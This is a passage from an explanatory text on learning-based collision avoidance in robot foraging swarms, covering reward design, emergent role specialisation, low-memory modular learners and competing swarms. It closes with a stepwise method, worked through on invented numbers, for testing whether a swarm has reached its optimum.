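| Adaptive EI | learns from EI, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a random choice in one collision out of ten | among the top four |

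The top four were too close to tell apart with confidence. This is weak evidence for learning, since robots that had learned nothing did about as well as robots that had. The result for random choice is also odd. If random choice picked evenly, three out of five choices went to methods that did badly when every robot used them, yet the group kept up with the best. Kaminka and Douchan drew attention to this, because robots react differently from one another under three of the top four rules.

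They then tested mixtures directly, giving twenty robots two versions of best evade, one lasting 20 milliseconds and the other 2 seconds. In some runs, each robot picked the short version with a fixed probability at every collision. In others, a fixed share of the robots always used the short version and the rest always used the long one. Both kinds of mixture delivered the most letters when the short version made up about 30 to 50 per cent of the choices. The two swarms that used only one version delivered the fewest.

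Robots that learned from EI did better than the hand-set mixtures they resembled. Robots with a learning rate of 0.5, which kept switching, beat those that chose again at every collision, and robots with a rate of 0.05, which settled on their choices, beat the swarm with fixed roles. These results are better evidence for learning than the seven-way comparison, because the hand-set mixtures are harder to beat than random choice among five methods.

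### Rewarding seconds or letters

A simulator can tell each robot how many letters the swarm has placed, so the researchers could check whether rewards based on time lose anything by ignoring the real score. Douchan and colleagues ran 8-minute simulations with four rewards based on letters:

- all robots' letters per second since the last collision
- the robot's own letters per second
- a difference reward, which subtracts the letters that neighbours would have placed in the time they lost
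- the aristocrat utility, which compares the robot's result with that of its average action

The researchers tested each reward in 103 to 112 runs, and the difference reward performed best. Robots using it still placed fewer letters than robots using any of the three time-based learners in the comparison. One of those learned from EI plus an estimated delay to neighbours. The other two learned from plain EI, one of them with WoLF-PHC, a rule that adjusts a robot's probabilities slowly while it is doing well and quickly while it is doing badly.

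The letter-based learners chose at random in one collision out of ten, and the time-based learners in only one out of fifty. Random choices reduce deliveries, so this difference favours the time-based learners and may account for part of the gap. A gap is also to be expected because robots deliver letters only occasionally. Many cycles between collisions end without a delivery, but the robot can measure time in every cycle.

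Learning from estimated delays also helped when the robots had all five methods to choose from. In one set, with durations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, the learners clearly beat both random choice and the simulator's own rule. In another set, with durations between 0.2 and 2 seconds, they were only slightly better.

The best estimate of the neighbours' delay depended on the learning rule. Kaminka and Douchan tried several estimates when they revisited the choice between the short and long evasion. With ordinary Q-learning, robots placed the most letters using plain EI. With the continuous-time version, which gives long cycles more weight, they placed the most using the estimate based on the robot's quickest method. A designer who changes the learning rule or the estimate therefore has to test the other again.

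### Four robots on a table, and then eight

The tabletop experiments used real Krembots on a surface of 150 by 80 cm, with eleven fixed stations and a lit corner as the home base. A robot that reached a station counted as having picked up an item. It then had to find the light, and afterwards another station. Krembots cannot work out their position, so they found the stations by wandering at random.

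At each collision, a robot moved in the emptiest direction for either half a second or ten seconds. Every run lasted an hour, and only items from the last 15 minutes counted, so the robots had 45 minutes to learn. Kaminka and Douchan do not state how many times they repeated each run, which matters because the gaps between some of the rules' results are small.

With four robots, the swarm did best when every robot used the half-second evasion. Robots that learned from EI with ordinary Q-learning collected fewer items, whether their learning rate was 0.5 or 0.05. Robots using the continuous-time version came very close to the best result. In effect, they all learned to use the short evasion, and they spent about 95 per cent of their time on it. Kaminka and Douchan attribute the other 5 per cent to exploration. This is plausible because, although the robots explored in only 2 per cent of collisions,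 a ten-second evasion takes far longer than a short one.

With eight robots on the same table, the best swarms were mixed. In the first comparison, the best swarms learned from EI with a rate of 0.05 and spent about half their time on each evasion. Robots that changed quickly, as in the 2010 work, did worse, the opposite of what early foraging work had suggested. Douchan and colleagues had already reported in 2019 that the slower learners clearly improved on the older method.

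The ten-second evasion probably wastes time in a sparse arena, because a robot already has room to work after driving for half a second. With twice as many robots, some of them help the others by leaving the crowd for a while.

Later experiments moved into simulation, which allows larger swarms. Hartman used 5 to 30 simulated Krembots, with food in either fixed or random places. The robots chose with a continuous-time bandit rule, and Hartman reports better results than with earlier methods, including the 2019 estimates. Some robots in these experiments learned to circle without collecting anything.

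### Why identical robots come to behave differently

All the robots in these swarms have the same body, program and reward, but some end up always making long evasions and others always making short ones. Kaminka and Douchan call such swarms heterogeneous and consider this diversity a main result of their experiments.

The reason is easiest to see in a case where each method loses value as more robots adopt it. Suppose robots that make short evasions stay near the nest and get in each other's way, while robots that make long ones scatter and crowd the rest of the arena. The following shares of time spent working are made up for a swarm of 20:

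| Robots using short evasions | Work share of a short evader | Work share of a long evader | Swarm average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 54% | 58% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% | 62.5% |
| 12 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 16 | 56% | 66% | 58% |
| 20 | 50% | – | 50% |

If all 20 robots start with long evasions, any robot that tries a short one does much better, so robots switch. Once 12 have switched, the two methods do equally well. A short evader that changed to long would drop from 62 to 61 per cent, and a long evader that changed to short would drop to 60.5. No robot gains by switching alone, so this split of 12 short evaders and 8 long ones is a Nash equilibrium. Which robots take which role depends on chance. A robot that has a few bad collisions early on with short evasions turns to long ones, and by the time it tries short ones again, enough others are using them that it no longer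 gains by switching.

The learning rate determines whether the roles last. At 0.05, an estimate takes about 14 collisions to move halfway to a new value, so a robot keeps its role through a run of bad luck. At 0.5, it moves that far after a single collision, and robots trade roles constantly. The share of robots in each role can be similar in both cases.

Selfish learners lose very little in this example, because 62 per cent is close to the best average of 62.5. That may be why plain EI did well in several experiments, even though it ignores the delay a robot causes. The loss depends on the numbers, and in the doorway the same kind of learner does badly.

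Learning robots will not necessarily specialise. In the aisle, keeping left or right becomes more useful as more robots do the same, so learners become alike. Tucker Balch found in 1999 that groups of up to eight simulated foragers seemed to do better when all the robots were the same. Kaminka and Douchan think his results differed from theirs because his robots could tell each other where the items and the home base were. They also concede that diversity is not always needed, as their own four-robot runs show.

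The overhead theorem is compatible with these results. Under the theorem, the robots should repeat one joint action, which can assign the short evasion to some robots and the long one to others.

### Learning with very little memory

In most of these experiments, a robot kept a single estimate for each method and used it for all collisions. Shtossel and Kaminka call this effective but brittle. A robot that knows where its neighbours are could choose a better response, but it would have to store an estimate for every action in every situation it might meet.

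The robots have little memory and processing power. A Krembot has 128 KB of memory, and another research robot, the Elisa-3, has only 8 KB. Such robots have clock speeds of 8 to 168 MHz, and some of their chips lack hardware support for decimal numbers.

Shtossel and Kaminka address this by giving each sensor its own small learner. The next table shows how much memory this saves for a robot that can drive in eight directions, if each estimate takes four bytes.

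| What the robot senses | Situations, one learner | Memory | Situations, one learner per sensor or square | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whether a neighbour is close, in 8 directions | 256 | 8 KB | 16 | 0.5 KB |
| whether a neighbour is close in 8 directions, and which way it is heading | 43,046,721 | 1.4 GB | 72 | 2.3 KB |
| whether each of 24 surrounding squares is occupied | 16,777,216 | 537 MB | 48 | 1.5 KB |

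With separate learners, the numbers of situations add instead of multiplying. Shtossel and Kaminka describe even the full table of 256 situations as too demanding for a physical robot. By this count, it would fit on a Krembot but not on an Elisa-3, whose entire memory it would fill. Separate learners become essential once a robot also tracks which way its neighbours are heading.

The modular robot has eight distance sensors around its body and handles a collision in these steps:

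1. A sensor detects another robot within 4 cm, and all eight learners wake up.
2. A learner whose own side is clear votes for driving that way.
3. A learner whose side is blocked votes for one of the eight directions, using a bandit rule and its past rewards.
4. A fixed procedure, the "council", adds up the votes, turns them into probabilities and draws a direction.
5. The robot drives that way at a fixed speed, goes back to work, and times the cycle until its next collision.
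6. All eight learners receive the same reward, whatever each of them voted for.

This design needs actions that the robot can combine. There is an obvious compromise between votes for two neighbouring directions, but not between "back off" and "take the right of way", so the design could not use the ready-made avoidance methods of the earlier experiments. To test how this affected performance, Shtossel and Kaminka let a full-state learner choose either among eight directions or among three ready-made methods. The learner did better with the directions.

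### Simulated Krembots in three arenas

The 2026 experiments used simulated Krembots in arenas of 1.5 square metres, with one home base in the middle, one in a corner, or two near opposite corners. The swarms had 4 to 36 robots, in steps of four. Each setting had 20 random starts. The robots learned for 12 simulated hours, then stopped learning and foraged for 20 minutes while the researchers counted the items.

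The experiments compared the modular learner, trained on the aligned reward with estimated delays, with four other rules. One picked directions at random. Another, dynamic window, is a fixed rule that sends the robot into the free space closest to its current heading. The other two, R-learning and continuous-time Q-learning, were full-state learners with 256 situations. R-learning is designed to maximize average reward.

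With the base in the middle, all the rules, including random choice, gave nearly the same result with up to 12 robots. There was little for a robot to learn, because collisions resolve themselves when there is plenty of space. Differences appeared in denser swarms. From 28 robots up, learning improved results. R-learning did best, and the modular learner did about as well as dynamic window.

A base in the corner made the task harder because robots could reach it from fewer sides, and results fell by a factor of up to 2.5. The modular learner again performed close to dynamic window, but it did worse as density rose. R-learning did well only in very dense swarms, and in sparse ones it did worse than even random choice.

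With two bases the robots could spread out, and they collected more than in the other arenas. The modular learner always beat random choice but trailed dynamic window. Shtossel and Kaminka suspect that two bases make the sensor readings ambiguous. The best response to the same blocked sensor may depend on which base a robot is heading for, and none of its learners has that information.

Dynamic window, a fixed rule that needs no training, did at least as well as the modular learner in all three arenas, except in dense crowds, where learners did better. But it also uses the robot's own heading, which the modular learner does not.

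The most surprising result came when Shtossel and Kaminka replaced the aligned reward with a selfish one, working time minus avoidance time. R-learning became much worse, but the modular learner collected about as many items as before, a result they do not explain.

The council's voting suggests an explanation. Suppose a single neighbour blocks the front sensor. The seven clear sensors each vote for their own direction, whatever the reward, and the blocked sensor's learner controls only the eighth vote. If it has learned the worst possible action, driving straight at the neighbour, every direction gets one vote and the robot moves at random. If it has learned to reverse, the robot reverses two times out of eight and otherwise takes one of the other clear directions. The choice of reward therefore has little effect on how the robot moves. The full-state learner is less protected from a bad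 reward because the reward shapes every choice it makes.

The council was meant to soften this by also giving some weight to the directions next to a favoured one. But in the published procedure the weight falls off over about 2 degrees and the directions are 45 degrees apart, so a neighbouring direction gets less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of a vote. In effect, the council only counts the votes for each direction. Shtossel and Kaminka plan to let the robots also learn how to combine the votes.

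When a simulated robot found an item, the simulator gave it its own position and that of the nearest base, information that real robots lack. The simulated robots also learned for twelve hours, far longer than the 45 minutes that the robots on the table had. Shtossel and Kaminka chose simulation partly to allow such long training.

### Faults in the machinery

Real robots do not notice every collision, but a robot that misses one simply learns nothing from it. It is harder to decide what a robot should do if it collides again during an evasion, for example 4 seconds into a ten-second one. Douchan and colleagues considered letting the robot finish the evasion, but settled on having it break off and choose again. The abandoned cycle gets an EI of 1, the worst possible. In a dense swarm, where interruptions are common, this rule counts heavily against long manoeuvres.

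Krembots can tell a wall from another robot, so on the tabletop they used a fixed routine for obstacles and learned only from encounters with other robots.

A robot that navigates by camera has a harder time making this distinction. The group at Bar Ilan University has found a simple aid, which is to move as locusts do, in short bursts with pauses. A robot that stops to look can tell which neighbours are stuck or too slow. Without the pauses, broken robots hold back the healthy ones that try to move along with them.

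### Swarms that compete for the same items

In *Competitive Multi-Swarm Systems*, Katz (2023) tested robots that did not all share a goal. Two swarms of simulated Krembots shared a 2 by 2 metre arena with two supply stations and a home base for each swarm. Robots used coloured lights to tell teammates from rivals. A swarm's score was the number of items it collected minus the number its rival collected.

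At a collision, a robot could turn to the emptiest direction or drive at the other robot to get in its way. The experiments used swarms of 3 to 25 robots, with 20 runs of each setting. Learning swarms trained for 50 minutes and then played a ten-minute match.

Katz first had two swarms compete using fixed strategies. When both swarms avoided all collisions, they scored about the same. When both attacked their rivals, the robots collected almost nothing. When one avoided and the other attacked, the avoiders won in sparse arenas and the attackers won in dense ones, with a tie at 36 robots. At high density, the attackers spent more of their time on collisions than their rivals did but still collected more items.

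The table shows roughly what share of a learning swarm came to attack, depending on what the rival swarm did.

| Robots in the arena | Attackers among the learners, against rivals that always avoid | Attackers among the learners, against rivals that always attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 8% | none |
| 26 | 32% | 3% |
| 30 | 61% | 7% |
| 36 | 98% | 26% |
| 50 | all | 76% |

Against avoiders, the learners switched over almost completely as the arena filled up, and they scored at least as well as their rivals at every density. Against attackers, they divided the work. In a full arena, three quarters fought and kept the rivals busy, while the rest collected items in the space this left. The learners won these matches at every density, and clearly in a full arena. The mechanism is the same as in the cooperative swarms, since attacking is worth less when enough teammates already do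 it.

How much the swarm gains by fighting depends on a weight that the designer has to set. The reward adds a robot's working time to a weighted share of its collision time, and the share counts as a gain when the robot drives at a rival. With Katz's usual weight of 0.125 and four of eight sensors active, a second spent blocking a rival counts as much as a sixteenth of a second of work. At a weight of 0.02, none of the learners in a crowd of 50 attacked, and the swarm either lost or did no better than its rivals. At 0.25, 78 per cent attacked. Robots that chose at random did better than those with the lowest weights, and the best weight varied with density.

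A difference reward, which includes a robot's estimated effect on others, did at least as well as a reward based only on the robot's own payoff, and did better against attackers. The choice of exploration rule mattered less than expected. Taking the action that looked best beat the UCB rule, and a version of UCB that forgets old rewards did worst.

Katz also tested the learners against rival swarms that were faster or larger. The learners beat one attacking swarm that was faster by a ratio of 7 to 6 and another that was larger by the same ratio. Against faster swarms that avoided every collision, they could only match whichever fixed strategy was better at that density, and they lost in sparse arenas, where no way of handling collisions could make up for the difference in speed.

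The learning robots also did no better than a simple avoidance strategy when half of the faster rivals attacked everyone and the other half avoided everyone. The two halves looked the same, so the learners had a single estimate for both. When Katz gave the halves different colours, letting the robots learn a separate response to each, the learning swarm beat every fixed alternative.

Katz suspects that collisions from the side distorted some of the measurements. The simulated robots detected collisions only with their front sensor, and in one set of matches the attacking swarm recorded almost twice as much time in collisions with its rivals as the avoiding swarm did.

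An attacking swarm and an avoiding swarm often collected more in total than two avoiding swarms. This may be because attackers pull some robots out of the traffic around the nests, much as long evasions did in the warehouse.

Katz finally tested a single swarm of 12 to 100 robots alone in the arena. A robot that met another could drive at it or turn away for 50, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds. Almost every robot learned to use the 50-millisecond turn, and the swarm collected as many items as a swarm that used that turn from the start.

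## Testing whether a swarm has reached its optimum

A learning swarm that outperforms fixed methods, random choice and hand-set mixtures could still fall short of the optimum, because there may be a better joint behaviour that nobody tried. Kaminka, Douchan and Wolf nevertheless wrote of "consistent optimal performance" in the published abstract of their 2019 paper. The version on Kaminka's own web page mentions only an evaluation in two domains. The experiments fit this more cautious version better, because the researchers never computed the optimum.

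A designer first has to decide what the swarm should maximise. Marshall and Reina (2024), in *On aims and methods of collective animal behaviour*, write that biologists long assumed honeybees choosing a nest site trade speed against accuracy. They argue that the bees more likely trade speed against value, because a colony benefits from the quality of the site it picks. A robot swarm might maximise items per hour, or items per hour minus running costs, and the two can have different optima.

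Seven steps then test how close the swarm is to its optimum. Each can expose a different fault, and all use the same invented example.

### The example swarm

Twelve robots forage in an arena, and each uses either a short or a long evasion when it is about to collide. Short evaders stay near the nest and delay each other, so each delivers 10.2 items per hour minus 0.5 for every short evader in the swarm, itself included. Long evaders keep out of the way and each always deliver 5 per hour. Each robot learns from a selfish reward, the number of items it delivers itself.

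| Short evaders | Items per short evader | Items per long evader | Swarm total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 | 60 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 5 | 68.4 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 5 | 73.5 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 5 | 73.2 |
| 8 | 6.2 | 5 | 69.6 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 5 | 62 |
| 12 | 4.2 | – | 50.4 |

The learners settle on ten short evaders and two long ones, and deliver 62 items. Both single-method swarms deliver fewer, so a designer who compared only these three swarms might call the result optimal.

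### 1. Bound the output from above

The simplest upper bound is the output of one undisturbed robot multiplied by the number of robots. If a lone robot delivers 10 items per hour, twelve can deliver at most 120. A swarm within a few per cent of this bound could improve very little. The example swarm reaches 52 per cent of it, but this comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to unavoidable crowding.

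The bound assumes that robots cannot help each other. According to *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, Ken Sugawara and coworkers found that doubling the number of robots that signalled to each other made them finish a foraging task more than twice as fast. Such a swarm could exceed the bound.

When items are scarce, the bound is too loose to be useful. Rosenfeld, Kaminka and colleagues (2008), in *A study of mechanisms for improving robotic group performance*, used a tighter one. They simulated robots that pass through each other and through obstacles. These robots lose no time to collisions but still compete for a limited supply of items. If twelve such robots delivered 108 items in the example, the swarm's share of the bound would rise to 57 per cent.

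A strong learner's performance is not an upper bound on how well a swarm can perform. Shtossel and Kaminka treat their full-state learner as an upper bound, although it sometimes did worse than random choice.

### 2. Find the true optimum in a small case

With few robots and few methods, a designer can simulate every combination. Suppose the robots distinguish two types of collision, head-on and from behind, and choose a short or long evasion for each. Each robot then has four possible policies. Four robots have 4⁴ = 256 joint policies, but if the robots are identical, it doesn't matter which robot has which policy, so there are only 35 different mixes. The designer can simulate all 35, then let the robots learn in the same small arena and check whether they find the best mix.

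This test can show that a learning method fails even where the optimum is known, but passing it proves less. In the example, four robots do best when they all use the short evasion, which gives 32.8 items per hour, and selfish learners choose this too. Selfish robots' interests conflict with the swarm's only when there are more than five robots.

The result is also optimal only among the listed policies. If the best behaviour changes during a run, for instance as the nearest items run out, a search over fixed policies will miss it.

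### 3. Sweep fixed mixes of methods

With a full-size swarm, the designer can still assign fixed roles and vary their proportions, as Kaminka's group did in the warehouse simulator. Twelve identical robots with two methods allow only 13 mixes of fixed roles, so the designer can test them all. In the example, the best mix is five short evaders and seven long ones, which yields 73.5 items. The learners' 62 items are 84 per cent of that.

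With more methods, testing every mix soon becomes impractical. Twenty robots with the five warehouse methods allow 10,626 mixes, and running each one 60 times for ten minutes would take about twelve years of simulated time. The designer then has to sample the mixes. The best sampled mix gives only a lower bound on the optimum, but a swarm that performs worse than that mix has not reached its optimum.

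### 4. Include random choice and a good fixed rule

Comparing the learners with robots that choose at random shows how much of the result comes from learning and how much from merely having several methods in use. If each of the twelve robots tossed a coin at every collision, about half would be short evaders at any time, though the number would fluctuate. The swarm would deliver about 72 items, ten more than the learners, so in this example learning does worse than random choice.

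The comparison should also include the best non-learning rule an engineer could install instead, such as the dynamic window rule that Shtossel and Kaminka used. Beating a poor fixed rule, such as backing off blindly, would be weak evidence that learning helps.

### 5. Change one robot at a time

To test for an equilibrium, the designer stops the learning and changes one robot's policy while the others keep theirs. The designer then reruns the swarm and records that robot's reward and the swarm's total reward.

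| Change to the learned mix of ten short and two long evaders | The robot's own items | Swarm total |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.2 (short) or 5.0 (long) | 62 |
| one short evader switches to long | falls from 5.2 to 5.0 | rises to 66.3 |
| one long evader switches to short | falls from 5.0 to 4.7 | falls to 56.7 |

No robot gains by switching alone, so the swarm is at a Nash equilibrium. Yet the swarm's total rises by 4.3 items when a robot switches from short to long evasion. This suggests that the reward is misaligned, because the robot would have gained from that switch under an aligned reward.

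If a robot can raise its own reward by switching, either the robots have not finished learning or their learning rule is poor. If no robot can raise its own reward or the total by switching alone, but the sweep found a better mix, the swarm is stuck at an inferior equilibrium, like the two robots that both keep right in the aisle. The designer then has to change the learning rule or the starting policies.

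The robot's own loss is much harder to measure than the swarm's gain. Suppose a robot's hourly count has a standard deviation of 2 items across runs, and the swarm's total has a standard deviation of 7. The designer would need about 800 runs of each setting for a difference of 0.2 items in one robot's count to be twice its standard error, but only 22 runs of each for the change of 4.3 items in the total.

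### 6. Swap the aligned reward for the selfish one

The designer now trains two swarms that differ only in their reward. With an exact difference reward, a short evader receives its own output minus the 0.5 items by which it reduces the output of each other short evader. If there are five, each receives 7.7 − 2 = 5.7, which is more than the 5 it would get as a long evader. A sixth would receive 7.2 − 2.5 = 4.7 and would do better with the long evasion. The swarm therefore settles at the optimum of five short evaders, and its output is 11.5 items per hour higher than the other swarm's.

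The designer should also test the version with estimated delays. If it also ends at 62 items, the estimate has not corrected the selfish reward.

If both rewards give the same output, the robots' interests may not conflict at this density, as with four robots in the example. Alternatively, the reward may have little influence on how the robots move, as was probably the case for the modular learner. The fifth step can help tell these apart, because a conflict of interest shows up as a switch that leaves the robot worse off but helps the swarm.

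### 7. Repeat over densities and random seeds

A test at one density is weak evidence about another. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared seven ways of handling collisions in groups of 1 to 30 simulated robots, with 100 trials of each combination. In groups of 10, the best method was a form of aggression, in which a robot that senses another nearby randomly either pushes on or backs away. In groups of 30, the best was "repel", in which both robots back away for 50 seconds.

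Each run also needs a fresh random seed, which sets where items and robots start. For learning swarms, both training and evaluation have to be repeated. Twenty evaluations of one trained swarm measure only that swarm, and another training run might settle on a different equilibrium. The designer should also look at each swarm's result, because if half the swarms deliver 73 items and half deliver 62, no swarm performs at the average of 67.5.

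Picking the best of many mixes tends to overestimate how good that mix is. If all 13 mixes in the sweep were equally good and the designer ran each one 20 times, the top-scoring mix would still look about 2.6 items better than it was. Running that mix again with new seeds corrects the bias.

### What to expect as robots are added

Research on interference, the time and space that robots lose to one another, predicts how output should change with group size. Goldberg and Mataric (1997), in *Interference as a Tool for Designing and Evaluating Multi-Robot Controllers*, proposed measuring interference to choose between ways of organising a group. Kaminka and Douchan explain that interference varies across the arena and that no single robot can compute it, because that requires measurements from inside every robot. An experimenter with a simulator can compute it, so it is useful for testing a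 swarm even though the robots cannot learn from it.

Lerman and Galstyan (2002), in *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*, turned interference into equations. Their model tracks how many robots are searching, heading home or avoiding each other, instead of following individual robots. It estimates the time a robot takes to carry an item home as

τₕ = τₕ⁰ × (1 + α′ × τ × N),

where τₕ⁰ is the time without collisions, α′ is the rate at which a homing robot meets each other robot, τ is the time to resolve one meeting, and N is the number of robots. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* uses 16 seconds for τₕ⁰, 0.08 per second for α′ and 3 seconds for τ. Five robots then need 16 × 2.2 = 35 seconds for each trip home.

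If τ stays at 3 seconds, this formula implies that output levels off as robots are added but never falls. But in simulations with one to ten robots, each avoidance took longer in larger groups, because a robot often needed several moves to get clear. The next table compares a constant τ with one that, for illustration, grows by 0.3 seconds per robot. Both cases leave out the time needed to find items.

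| Robots | Items per minute, τ fixed at 3 s | Items per minute, τ growing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 11.6 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 12.9 | 4.9 |

When avoidance times grow, output peaks at six or seven robots. The full model, which also counts robots avoiding each other while searching, has a best group size too, and its predictions agreed well with the simulations. A later model of this kind, in *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021), agreed closely with experiments on large swarms at constant density. When the items did not lie in clusters that robots could easily exploit, it still followed the trend but had trouble predicting how many robots were homing or avoiding.

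*Towards Swarm Calculus* (Hamann, 2012) proposes a general curve for a swarm's output as a function of its size N, a × Nᵇ × e^(cN) with c below zero. The term Nᵇ represents the benefit of more robots, and e^(cN) represents their interference with each other. The curve fits Lerman and Galstyan's foraging data and two other swarm tasks, although Hamann chose the exponential because it fitted best. Output peaks at b/|c| robots. If b is 1, each robot at the peak delivers only about 37 per cent of what it would deliver without interference. By this curve, even a swarm of the best size falls far short of the upper bound in the first step.

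On this curve, two group sizes, one too small and one too large, can also have the same output. A designer whose swarm matches a target therefore has to test a slightly smaller and a slightly larger swarm to find out which side of the peak the original is on.

Another indicator is coordination cost, the time or fuel each robot spends on coordination. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared seven methods at each group size and found that methods with lower coordination cost collected more items. The correlation was −0.94 on average when they measured cost in time, and −0.95 when they measured it in fuel. This supports using avoidance time as a stand-in for items collected, but it ranks only the methods they tried. One of the seven was a swarm of robots that pass through each other, which has zero coordination cost by construction and so strengthens the correlation. The relationship also holds only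 within a group size, since a lone robot has no coordination cost and still collects little.

In their measurements, the best method for 10 robots and the best for 30 produced almost the same crowding around the home base, with robots covering about 18 per cent of the area within half a metre of it and 15 per cent within a metre. If this pattern holds in another arena, a swarm that is much more or less crowded at the home base than the best swarm found so far is probably using the wrong method for its size.

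### The number of robots is part of the optimum

Twelve robots using the best behaviour for their group size may perform worse than ten using theirs. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' arena, robots using the aggression method collected the most pucks in a group of 13, an average of 30.84 out of 40, and fewer in larger groups. The best method also depends on group size. When Rosenfeld and colleagues varied how long robots backed away, 5 seconds was best for 10 robots, 20 seconds for 20 and 50 seconds for 30. A designer therefore has to search over group sizes and methods together.

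Self-interested robots will not withdraw when there are too many of them. Suppose that in another invented swarm each of n robots delivers 10 − 0.5n items per hour. The total is highest with ten robots, at 50 items, and falls to 37.5 with fifteen. A sixteenth robot would still deliver 2 items, so a selfish reward favours joining, but the total would fall to 32. Its difference reward for joining is therefore −5.5, compared with zero for staying parked. Adding "stay parked" to the list of actions lets the sweep find the best group size, and an aligned reward can then make surplus robots withdraw.

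Accounting for energy use lowers the best swarm size further. If each robot uses energy worth 2 items per hour, the net total is highest with eight robots, at 32 items per hour, compared with 30 for ten robots. Some designers will still keep a few spare robots in the arena to take over when others fail.

The peak can also disappear if the designer changes the arena. When Rosenfeld and colleagues let robots drop each puck where they found it instead of at one home base, adding robots never lowered output, and the methods differed much less. Adding a second nest may therefore raise output more than a better learning rule would.

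### Whether the swarm needs to learn at all

Wilkerson (2026), in *A learner-free swarm approximates the explore–exploit equilibrium allocation*, tests a swarm without learning or reward. Its 200 simulated foragers search with many short moves and occasional long ones. A forager that finds food becomes active, and a neighbour joins it if at least 18 per cent of the neighbour's own neighbours are active. In a dense crowd this share tends to fall, so recruitment stops and foragers leave to search again.

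The foragers spread over the food patches roughly in proportion to how rich the patches were, as they would at a Nash equilibrium in which foragers at a patch share its food. When Wilkerson stopped recruits from moving towards a find, the foragers no longer spread this way. The swarm did not reach the exact equilibrium, because some foragers still got much more food than others.

Wilkerson then compared the swarm with trained neural-network learners that had the same sensors and movements. Each score is a share of the physical maximum, which is the most the foragers could eat if they could be placed freely.

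| Food supply | No learning | Best learner | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| clustered | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| scarce | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The comparison is a good model for the fourth and seventh steps. It has a ceiling, a random baseline and 16 seeds. To support the claim of a tie, Wilkerson tested whether the difference in the clustered field was smaller than 0.02, about 3 per cent of the distance between random behaviour and the ceiling. Failing to detect a difference would have been weaker evidence, because small, noisy experiments often miss real differences.

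A swarm can reach the system optimum without reaching this equilibrium. Suppose two patches yield 30 and 10 items per hour, and eight robots share whatever their patch yields. At the equilibrium, six robots go to the first patch and two to the second, and each gets 5. If they split four and four, the shares are unequal but the total is still 40. In such a game, how closely the swarm matches the equilibrium does not indicate its total, so the scores in the table are the better test.

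Despite this result, foraging robots may still need to learn at the nest. Wilkerson's foragers recruit each other through a built-in signal, and the model contains no collisions. The swarm also reached only 45 per cent of the optimum when the task changed to a simplified game in which each patch gave a fixed reward however many foragers used it, while learners reached 80 to 97 per cent. Learning is most useful when the designer does not know the density or the payoffs in advance. For a swarm of known size in a known arena, a sweep may find a fixed mix that works as well as learning.

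### Signs of failure

Some results should make a designer doubt that a swarm is near its optimum, or that learning helped:

- Working time rises but the number of items does not. Hartman's circling robots are an example.
- The advantage vanishes at another density. The designer may have tuned the reward or the learning rate to one level of crowding.
- The gain is within the noise. In the example, the learners beat the all-long swarm by 62 to 60. With 20 runs each and a standard deviation of 7, the standard error of that difference is 2.2, larger than the difference itself.
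- Output exceeds the upper bound. Either the robots are helping each other in a way the bound leaves out, or the count is wrong.
- Output drops when the designer stops the learning. The swarm may have depended on robots constantly switching methods, and a snapshot of their choices then does not preserve what made it work.
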